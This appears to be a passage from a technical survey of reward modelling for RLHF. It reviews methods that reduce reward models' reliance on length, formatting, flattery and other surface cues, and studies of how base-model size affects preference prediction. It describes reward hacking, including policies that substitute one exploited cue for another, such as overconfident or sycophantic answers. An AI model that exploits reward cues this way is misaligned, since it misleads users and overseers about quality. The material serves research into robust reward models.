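Most developers cannot afford to pretrain separate base models, and ensembles built on one base model may bring only modest gains, as Yang and colleagues found with an ensemble of three.

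*WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network, so that only one model has to be run. In its summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. When the network is frozen and only linear heads are trained, averaging the weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging the models' outputs. When the whole network is trained, the scores are only approximately equal, and the approximation depends on the models having started from the same pretrained weights.

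Averaging the weights of two reward models can produce a model that rewards a cue neither original used. Suppose one reward model computes the features (correctness, length) and has the head weights (1, 0). Another computes the same features in the opposite order, (length, correctness), and has the head weights (0, 1). Both score responses only by correctness. Averaging their weights makes each feature half correctness and half length, with a head weight of 0.5 on each, so the merged model's score is half correctness and half length. Models that start from the same pretrained network usually keep their features in matching positions, which prevents this.

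Weight averaging therefore can't easily use the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It can reduce errors that arise by chance during fine-tuning, but a preference that all the averaged models inherited will remain.

Later work on ensembles that need less compute found a similar limit. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews a design that puts several linear heads on one shared network, and a comparison of this design with ensembles whose members each have their own LoRA adapters. The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. This is probably because heads trained on the same hidden states and preference comparisons tend toward the same solution, while separate adapters let the hidden states differ too.

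Combining reward models from different families is another way to get variety without new pretraining. Llama's and Gemma's opposite leanings on agency and communion could partly cancel, though the scores would need rescaling first. For the "greatest thing" question in the 2025 study, one Gemma-based model's scores averaged −30.4 with a variance of 12, while ArmoRM, which is based on Llama, averaged 0.03 with a variance below 0.001. A simple average of the two would follow the Gemma-based model almost entirely. Gemma and Qwen both favor communion, so combining them would reinforce that preference.

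## Methods that reduce reliance on length, formatting and other surface cues

Averaging several reward models preserves any reliance on length that they share. Researchers have therefore also tried to remove surface cues directly, by changing the hidden state or the loss during training, changing the preference data, or editing a finished model. The training comparisons alone can't distinguish a cue from a real improvement when the two usually occur together, so every method needs additional information, such as a list of known cues, the prompt, or a benchmark on which the cue favors the worse response.

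### Dividing the hidden state

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a known cue. It uses two reward heads, one for quality and one for length, so that the developer can keep the quality score and discard the length score. InfoRM, also from 2024, does not name a cue. It compresses the hidden state h into a random code z and aims to maximize

I(z; preference) − λ I(h; z)

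I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The first term keeps whatever helps predict the preference, and the second penalizes everything else. This removes details unrelated to the labels but keeps length if it helps predict them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by giving the unwanted information its own place. (They are a different team from the one behind GRM.) Their model, CausalRM, has four parts:

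1. An encoder turns h into two random vectors, a "causal" one, z꜀, and a "non-causal" one, zₙ.
2. A linear reward head reads only z꜀ and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. A decoder reconstructs h from both vectors, so the encoder cannot simply throw information away.
4. An adversary tries to predict the preference from zₙ. Its gradient reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

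The combined loss is

L = L_reward + λ₁ KL꜀ + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ KLₙ − λ₄ L_adversary

The two KL terms pull the vectors toward standard normal noise, which limits how much information each can carry. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce L_adversary and the encoder's weights to increase it.

This loss separates information that predicts the labels from information that does not, but it does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones that are also predictive. If chosen responses are usually longer, the adversary could use length information in zₙ to predict the labels, so the loss encourages the encoder to move that information into z꜀, where the reward head can use it.

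The measured results are still better than those of the alternatives. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over three runs, for models built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 networks.

| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar sets | Mathematics, new sets | Dialogue, familiar sets | Dialogue, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
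| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

The gain is slightly larger on new sets than on familiar ones. But every model scores higher on the new mathematics sets, so their problems are easier and they are a mild test of generalization. CausalRM lowers accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 60.2% to 58.4%.

In a second test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the dialogue data and 20% of the rejected ones, then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common on both sides. The standard model scored 11.4 points lower on familiar sets and 5.8 lower on new ones than it did when trained on clean data. The drops were 4.0 and 2.5 points for InfoRM, and 1.7 and 1.1 for CausalRM. This is better than the training objective would suggest. If the insertions were independent, the chosen response had the phrase in 94% of the training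 pairs where only one response did, so a compressed code would be expected to keep it. The result is good evidence that CausalRM resists this cue, but it is still unclear why.

The advantage carries over to reinforcement learning. On the new mathematics sets, the starting policy answered 80.0% of problems correctly. Training against the standard reward model raised this to 83.1%, and CausalRM raised it to 89.6%. With InfoRM it fell to 49.9%, but Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM themselves, and its developers might have tuned it better.

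### What a guarantee requires

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when it is possible to separate spurious from genuine information. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and that the text determines the values of those variables. They also assume a label S for the cue, such as whether a response contains a flattering phrase. The spurious variables vary with S, and the remaining variables, Z꜀, are independent of S.

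Under these assumptions and one further condition, a model that exactly reproduces the joint distribution of texts and labels recovers all the information in Z꜀ and nothing else, though possibly in different coordinates. The further condition is that any event that depends on the spurious variables must have a different probability under at least two values of S. Two values, such as "short" and "long", are enough if every spurious variable shifts between them.

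The independence assumption makes the theorem less useful for reducing reliance on length. If longer answers in the data tend to be more complete, completeness is not independent of length, so it falls outside Z꜀ and is missing from the representation that the theorem guarantees.

A second theorem doesn't need the label S, but it requires several annotators. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some subset of the hidden variables, plus noise whose distribution allows the reward to be recovered. The hidden variables and the annotators' weights must also vary enough to test every direction. Under these conditions, the theorem shows that the variables shared by all the annotators can be recovered. These are the genuine qualities only if every annotator cares about every genuine quality and no surface cue influences all the annotators. Length violates this last condition if every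 annotator tends to prefer longer answers. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that length could not then be distinguished from a real cause of quality.

In practice, they approximate the first theorem with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few random variables and reconstructs it. Its loss is

L = L_reconstruction + β KL + λ HSIC(Z꜀, S)

HSIC measures statistical dependence, so the last term penalizes any dependence between Z꜀ and the cue. A small network then learns rewards from Z꜀ alone. On synthetic data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true versions of Z꜀ predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83.

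The tests on text used small BERT-based models and planted cues. In one test, the training data associated the phrase "Yes, you are right." with correct answers. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened or reversed these associations and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
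|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |
| Trained on Z꜀ | 63% | 60% |

On the reviews, the separation explains only part of the gain. A reward model that took all the hidden variables as input, including the spurious ones, still reached 55%, so most of the improvement over 31% came with the compression itself. Leaving out the spurious variables had a clearer effect on a direct measure of reliance on the cue, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

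### Making the score depend on the prompt

Length and formatting are properties of the response alone. In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed splitting a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on how the prompt and response fit together.

With a linear head, any component shared by two responses' hidden states cancels out of the difference between their scores, so a component that encodes only the prompt can't change their ranking. The prompt affects the ranking only through features that the base model computes from the prompt and response together, such as whether the response addresses the question. A reward model that doesn't use such features ranks two responses in the same order for every prompt.

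A score that ignores the prompt can be accurate on the training data but inaccurate on prompts from other sources. Suppose detailed answers are better for 80% of the training prompts and short answers are better for the rest. A model that always prefers detail is 80% accurate, both on these prompts and on new ones from the same source. If only 40% of the prompts in a new setting call for detail, its accuracy falls to 40%. When annotators often disagree, the 20% of training pairs that contradict the rule are also hard to distinguish from noise.

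Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure the connection by working backward from the response to the prompt. Their method, CARP, first trains a decoder:

1. They collect 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state by a small number of active features, converts each response into a list of features.
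3. A linear decoder learns to predict, from these features, Llama 3 8B's hidden state for the prompt.
4. For any new response, the squared error of this prediction is a score s. A low s means that the response reveals a lot about its prompt.

The four responses differ in length and tone but share a prompt, so the decoder does best by using what they have in common. The researchers tested it on pairs of an original response and a longer or more flattering rewrite. Its error was lower on the original in 87.7% of pairs. This figure was 79.3% with one response per prompt and 83.3% with 80,000 separate prompts, so varied responses to the same prompt helped more than additional prompts.

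The reward model then trains with

L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ + k(s₁ − s₂))

where 1 marks the chosen response, 2 the rejected one, and k is a constant. Suppose the chosen response fits its prompt better, so that k(s₁ − s₂) is −1. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the training step is larger. When the chosen response fits worse, the step is smaller. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the annotator's choice and the fit to the prompt agree.

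The table gives RewardBench accuracy after training on 70,000 pairs. It includes RRM, a 2024 method that makes the same connection by adding training pairs. Some of these pairs compare a response with one written for a different prompt, and others are ties between two such off-topic responses.

| Base model | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
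| Gemma 2 2B | Standard | 97.8% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RRM | 96.4% | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CARP | 96.9% | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

Both methods improve accuracy on hard chat and reasoning but reduce it on safety. A refusal often reveals little about the request, so CARP's decoder treats it as off topic even when it is the right answer. Lu and colleagues limit the drop in safety accuracy by switching off the extra term for the roughly 7% of pairs in which the chosen response has a much higher error. Their comparison with RRM is approximate because they had to modify RRM's loss, as the Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties.

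A smaller test on about 100 helpfulness questions compared longer and shorter versions of the same content. The standard 9-billion-parameter model favored one length in about 75% of pairs, while CARP split almost evenly between the two. In 64% of pairs, CARP also preferred an on-topic response to an equally polished one that drifted off topic, compared with 50% for the standard model. In best-of-8 sampling, the responses CARP selected were 3% shorter, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

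The decoder's error does not measure response quality. It was lower for the chosen response in only 48.7% of ordinary preference pairs, and an answer can be on topic but wrong. The theory behind CARP also assumes that style is independent of the prompt, which is false whenever the user asks for a particular style.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Like RRM, Crome (2025) changes the data. It edits the attributes that should determine quality and trains on the resulting counterfactual pairs, which gives the reward model examples where a real improvement decides the label. These methods need new text, whereas *Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing pairs and changes their weights in training. As described earlier, those weights transferred between models.

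The procedure estimates how each training pair affects the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard groups:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Sample many slightly different settings of its weights that still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair and each RM-Bench group, calculate how the pair's loss and the group's loss vary together across these samples. The result, called a susceptibility, estimates how the group's loss would change if the pair counted for more.
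4. Choose a target change in the three losses. The main experiment used (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard.
5. Solve for the smallest reweighting that should produce this change, and retrain.

The weight of pair j is

ρⱼ = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ

where χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺ its pseudo-inverse, dμ the target and α the strength. Some weights come out negative. The method then swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which happened to 5.3% of the pairs.

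A second version used separate targets for five subject areas. The results below are averages over five runs with Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows the average effect of style, converted from the gap between Easy and Hard into log-odds, the scale used earlier to compare style with correctness.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% | 1.13 |
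| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% | 0.38 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% | 0.71 |

Reweighting with three targets removes about two-thirds of the effect of style. Accuracy on the Normal group, where the styles match, hardly changes, so the model relies less on style without getting better at recognizing correct answers. Accuracy rises by 36 points on hard chat comparisons but by only 0.3 points on code.

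The largest side effect appeared on safety prompts that deserve an answer, where accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The longer response was better because it answered the question, but reweighting had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Resetting the weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the gain on the Hard group.

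RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the improvement there partly measures how well the method hit its target. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though the researchers consulted it when choosing the settings, and both versions lose accuracy on it. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, though reusing the weights on related models spreads that computation across them.

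### Removing a direction from a finished model

If a cue lies along one direction of the hidden state, a developer can remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for length with answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They averaged the final hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. The corrected hidden state is

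h′ = h − (p · h) p

With a linear head, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · p) p, so the correction is a small edit to the head.

The researchers tested it by comparing incorrect answers of about 180 words with correct answers in two versions, a concise one of about 170 words and a verbose one of about 480. A model that judges only correctness should be equally accurate with both versions.

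| Reward model | Concise, before → after | Verbose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The older model rewarded verbosity and beyond that could not recognize correct answers. The four newer models penalized verbosity, probably because their developers had curated the data to prevent a preference for long answers. The correction narrows the gap in every case and lowers average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper's claim of no significant loss is based on a generous margin of five points.

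The correction changed the relationship between scores and length differently outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.611 to 0.067, as intended, but raised the correlation for the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.267 to 0.305. Fein and colleagues expected the rise because the correction undoes the Skywork model's penalty on long answers. But that penalty was measured on mathematics, where the correction moved the model toward neutrality. On RewardBench 2, the model's scores already rose with length, so the correction moved the correlation further from zero. The increase is not necessarily an error, since longer responses may be better on some of these prompts.

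A direction learned on one kind of text can also contain more than the cue. Suppose the hidden state has the coordinates (correctness, length) and the head's weights are (1, 0.5). If verbose answers in the sample are also slightly more careful, the measured direction might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it leaves the weights (0.4, −0.3). The head now weights correctness less than half as much as before and penalizes length, even though the correction works perfectly on the text used to measure the direction.

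The researchers seem to have run into this problem, since they measured a new direction for AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. With directions suited to the prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt in best-of-64 sampling, from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

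The same method works on hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing the corresponding direction nearly eliminated this drop. The method fails on agreement with the user. Even on questions they could otherwise answer, the five models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this rate without reducing justified agreement or causing other harm, because the direction also carries useful information.

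Length also carries useful information. Fein and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and then perform poorly in practice. The risk is clearest when the prompt calls for a particular length, such as a detailed guide or a single sentence. A fixed correction removes the same direction from the representations in both cases, so it can weaken the features a reward model needs to check whether a response has the requested length or format.

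### Editing neurons

A more selective edit changes individual neurons. *SteerRM*, a comparison method in *Patterning in Practice*, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for Markdown formatting and suppresses them whenever the reward model runs. In its main experiment, the method raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard group and lowered it by 5.5 points on the Easy group.

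Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, target five cues at once: length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They measure each cue with a simple count in 500 RewardBench examples and find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it. When the reward model scores a response, their method, CIRM, replaces these neurons' activity with their median values, so later layers receive the same values from these neurons for both responses in a pair. CIRM edits less than 2% of the neurons, mostly in early layers.

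The table compares CIRM with two length corrections on RM-Bench. The first subtracts a fixed amount of reward per character, and the second estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate. The 2-billion-parameter model is one of the GRM models, and FsfairX is an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.

| Correction | GRM 2B: Easy | GRM 2B: Hard | FsfairX: Easy | FsfairX: Hard |
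|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Estimated length effect | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard, but it does so mostly by changing very little. It gains 1.9 points on Hard with one model and loses 0.8 with the other. The estimated correction overcorrects FsfairX, which becomes much more accurate when style favors the wrong answer than when it favors the right one, so its bias toward elaborate responses becomes a bias against them.

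CIRM had larger effects on policies. The researchers used each corrected reward model to label responses to 60,000 prompts, then trained a policy on the labels with DPO. For Llama 3 8B with labels from the GRM model, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% and the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. Both results are slightly higher than those obtained with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For Gemma 2 9B, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.4 points and the ordinary win rate fell by 0.6. Response length barely changed in either case, so the improvements may not come from a weaker preference for length.

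### Reward bias substitution

Correcting for one cue can increase a policy's reliance on another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. The main demonstration is their reinforcement-learning experiment, in which a length penalty produced shorter but overconfident answers.

To correct a reward for an unwanted cue, researchers usually take a fixed set of responses, estimate the reward's dependence on each cue by linear regression, and subtract the part due to the unwanted cue. If they check the correction by repeating the regression on the same responses, the subtraction guarantees that the dependence on that cue is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. But a policy trained on the corrected reward produces different responses, in which the cues may relate differently to each other and to the reward.

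A cue can grow even though its weight in the reward stays the same. Suppose the reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, and both features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting policy's responses. The average of each feature then shifts by its covariance with the reward, according to the formula for the best policy with β = 1.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in (length, confidence) before correction | Shift after removing the weight on length |
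|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1) |

In the first row, removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, because longer answers there were less confident and the two rewards had partly offset each other. In the last row, responses still get longer even though length is not rewarded, because confident answers there tend to be longer. Substitution in this example therefore depends on how the cues are related, and in some cases correcting one cue also reduces another.

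Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another cue or one that overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Tracking several cues in the trained policy's own responses is enough to distinguish the three outcomes.

Their evidence that substitution happens in practice is weaker than their proof. They tested only one reward model and one policy, with four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, although comparison with runs without a penalty does show that the penalty caused the substitution. They also find that length and sycophancy are related in the responses of eight language models, so the conditions for substitution exist more widely. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to confirm that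 a bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another cue, so those methods may have worked, but their success is unproven.

Correcting several cues together could prevent some of this. In the example above, removing the weights on both length and confidence stops both shifts, however the two cues are correlated. But the policy can still exploit a cue that nobody listed. For example, CIRM's five cues include neither confidence nor sycophancy. CausalRM needs no list, but its loss can't identify a cue that predicts the labels, and reweighting by susceptibilities can only correct what its benchmark measures.

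Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing any correction, including one for several cues, on at least two policies, using best-of-n sampling or further training. The tests should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The mathematics experiments with CausalRM do part of this by checking the trained policy's final answers against known solutions. The answers improved, and the same policies could also be used to measure whether confidence or any other cue increased.

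## Whether larger base models predict human preferences better on new material

A larger base model could reduce the need for corrections like these. If its hidden states make correctness or relevance easier to extract, a reward model trained from it is less likely to rely on length and formatting. Size could help in two ways, which need separate evidence. A larger reward model may rank unseen responses more accurately, and its scores may stay closer to true quality when best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning selects for high scores. More accurate ranking on an ordinary test set does not guarantee the second benefit, because optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates, and the test set may contain few of them.

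### Early trends with size and data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. They used about 140,000 comparisons from conversations with language models, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses or, when trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one.

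Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size. On such a trend, growing a model from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds as many percentage points as growing it from 10 to 100 billion. The trends were more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for a mixture of the two, and an older set of summary comparisons fit them less well. Larger models were also better at judging both qualities at once, and they were less sensitive to the proportions of the two in the training data.

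These held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so HHH-Alignment is a better test of new material. The reward model scored 86% on it, compared with a mean of 75% that another group had reported for people. In its few confident mistakes, the model preferred a polished, detailed but subtly wrong response to a better one that admitted ignorance. For example, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues had written these responses by hand, whereas the training responses all came from language models, which may explain the mistakes.

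Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. When people disagree this much, a larger model can get better at predicting one group's choices without getting better at predicting another's.

### Learning from forum votes first

Before training on these comparisons, Bai and colleagues trained their models on a much larger set of preferences. Askell and colleagues had proposed this step, preference model pretraining, in 2021. A language model first learns to rank answers from public forums by their votes, then learns from a smaller set of comparisons made specifically to train preference models. Wang and colleagues report that the 2021 study showed the first step reduces the number of human comparisons needed later. But the study used only 5,000 human comparisons,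 tested models on data similar to their training data, and did not examine the effect of scaling up the first step.

*WorldPM* examines whether larger base models predict human preferences better on new material. Wang and colleagues took questions from StackExchange, sampled two answers with different net votes, and labeled the one with more votes as chosen, counting the questioner's acceptance as one extra vote. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting pairs, about 15 million in total, with the Bradley-Terry loss, in a single pass and with the same settings for each size.

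They had first compared forums by training the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each, and had also trained it on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ArmoRM for reference. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness that GPT-4 labeled and people then checked.

| Training source | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
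|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Training on mathematics alone barely lowers performance, even on chat and safety, and Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer between domains. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results, in which explicit reward models trained on mathematics scored slightly below chance on chat. A likely reason is that models learn different things from the two mathematics datasets. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions, so correctness was the main thing to learn. The forum answers in Wang and colleagues' data also differ in clarity, completeness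 and relevance, which matter for any question. How good answers differ from bad ones in the training data may therefore affect transfer more than the subject of the prompts does.

The choice of forum had a much larger effect than the choice of board. With the same base model and number of pairs, replacing Reddit with StackExchange added 17 points on RMB. Wang and colleagues suspect that StackExchange's strict moderation makes its votes more reliable.

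### Three patterns as models grow

After the models had trained on all 15 million pairs, the effect of model size depended on the kind of test. Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on each test set at many points in training, so a falling loss means more forum data improved the model's predictions.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: planted errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
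| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge and exact instructions | No improvement on any test | Falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all tests |
| Subjective: Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's choices | Does not fall | Does not fall | Does not fall |

The adversarial losses follow a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduces the loss by about the same percentage. Reward models may therefore overrate well-written but flawed answers partly because they are trained on too little data.

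The objective tests give the clearest evidence that the base model matters. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest learned something from them that consistently helped it recognize correct programs and solutions. This fits the account of pretrained features. A reward model has to score a solution in a single pass, so forum votes can teach it to reward correctness only if its hidden states already encode correctness well enough. Other features of popular answers may be easier for smaller models to learn, and those features can lead to wrong scores on difficult problems.

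Wang and colleagues describe this as an emergent ability. They tested only three model sizes, with a tenfold gap between the two largest, so their results can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or develops gradually. They also report that the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, along with a brief spike in the gradients. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had found a more general representation of preference. A single event in one training run is weak evidence for this, since it could also reflect unstable training.

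### Why the subjective results are flat

The subjective tests are closest to what people usually mean by human preference, so their results matter most here. On these tests, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models perform about the same, though the 1.5-billion-parameter model differs clearly from the others.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy could be part of the problem. Suppose a model's ranking matches the annotators' choices on 65% of pairs. If the two scores in each pair always differ by 1 point, the average loss is 0.66. If they differ by 3 points, the loss is 1.10, although the accuracy is the same. A model's loss can therefore rise as it grows more confident with training, even if it ranks responses just as well. But overconfidence is not the whole explanation, because more forum training still brought no improvement when Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit each test set.

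The preferred explanation is that the models come to rely less on style while the judges continue to reward it. Early in training, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models relied on length more than the forum voters did. Accuracy was about 82% when the chosen answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed fairly stable while the second rose steadily. The correlation between a model's choices and length or Markdown also fell with more data and larger models, as the work on extractability would predict.

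To test whether style accounts for the flat results, they fitted a combined score for each test set:

R = αD + β · Z

Here D is the difference between the two responses' reward scores, and Z lists their differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. α and β are the weights that best predict the annotators' labels. The predictions for every model can then use any style preference the annotators have, so a model no longer loses points when its reward scores don't reflect that preference.

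With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's choices. The effect of the correction grew with training and with model size, as expected if larger models rely less on style. But it made little difference on HelpSteer2's expert ratings, where the loss was also flat. Style therefore partly explains the missing benefit of size, but it can't explain why more forum data failed to help on all three test sets.

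Disagreement between judges is another possible cause, because random disagreement limits how low any model's loss can go. It would make the curves level off, and combined with growing confidence it could make them rise. However, models still seem to have room to improve despite this noise. The forum-trained 7-billion-parameter model in the source comparison ranked 62.8% of PPE's human votes correctly, and newer reward models exceed 75% on the same votes.

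StackExchange voters reward answers that solve a technical problem, while Arena users may want something else, such as warmth or detail. A larger model that predicts the voters' preferences more accurately would not necessarily predict those of Arena users better. RMGAP also found only limited benefits from greater size for preferences that vary between users.

Best-of-n sampling gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues used each model to choose among 256 responses, then had a language model judge the selected ones. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts whose judge is told to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model selected clearly better responses than the 7-billion-parameter one, and performance improved up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, results followed response length, and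 the difference between the two sizes was clear only after a correction for length. The larger model achieved its best AlpacaEval result after 0.6 million pairs.

### After training on human preferences

Comparing models after they have also trained on ordinary preference data tests the effect of size more fairly, because they have had a chance to learn what users of AI assistants want. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, starting from either the original language model or its forum-trained version. The table gives accuracy on PPE's human votes, corrected for style.

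| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B, forum first | 72B | 72B, forum first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The larger model scores higher in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. With about 16,000 votes in the test, sampling error on each score is only about 0.4 points, so this is good evidence that a larger base model predicts people's choices better. The benefit is modest for a tenfold increase in size. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on RLHFlow instead of HelpSteer2 helps more, adding 2.9 points. The amount of data does not fully explain this gain, because UltraFeedback has fourteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 and gives no improvement in the smaller model.

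Size helps much more when the answer depends on knowledge. On PPE's multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the RLHFlow-trained models without forum training score 68.0% at 7 billion parameters and 79.0% at 72 billion. On RM-Bench mathematics, the score rises from 76.6% to 87.8% between the same two sizes.

Forum training helps most when the later dataset is small. The following results are for the 72-billion-parameter model, without and then with forum training.

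| Test | HelpSteer2 | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|
| PPE mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| RM-Bench code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| OffsetBias (polished but wrong answers) | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| RMB harmlessness | 69.4% → 70.3% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

*WorldPM* reports these gains as percentages of the starting score, so it lists the 8.6-point increase on code as 14%. Results on safety are mixed. Wang and colleagues think this is because the forum-trained models become more cautious about requests that only sound harmful.

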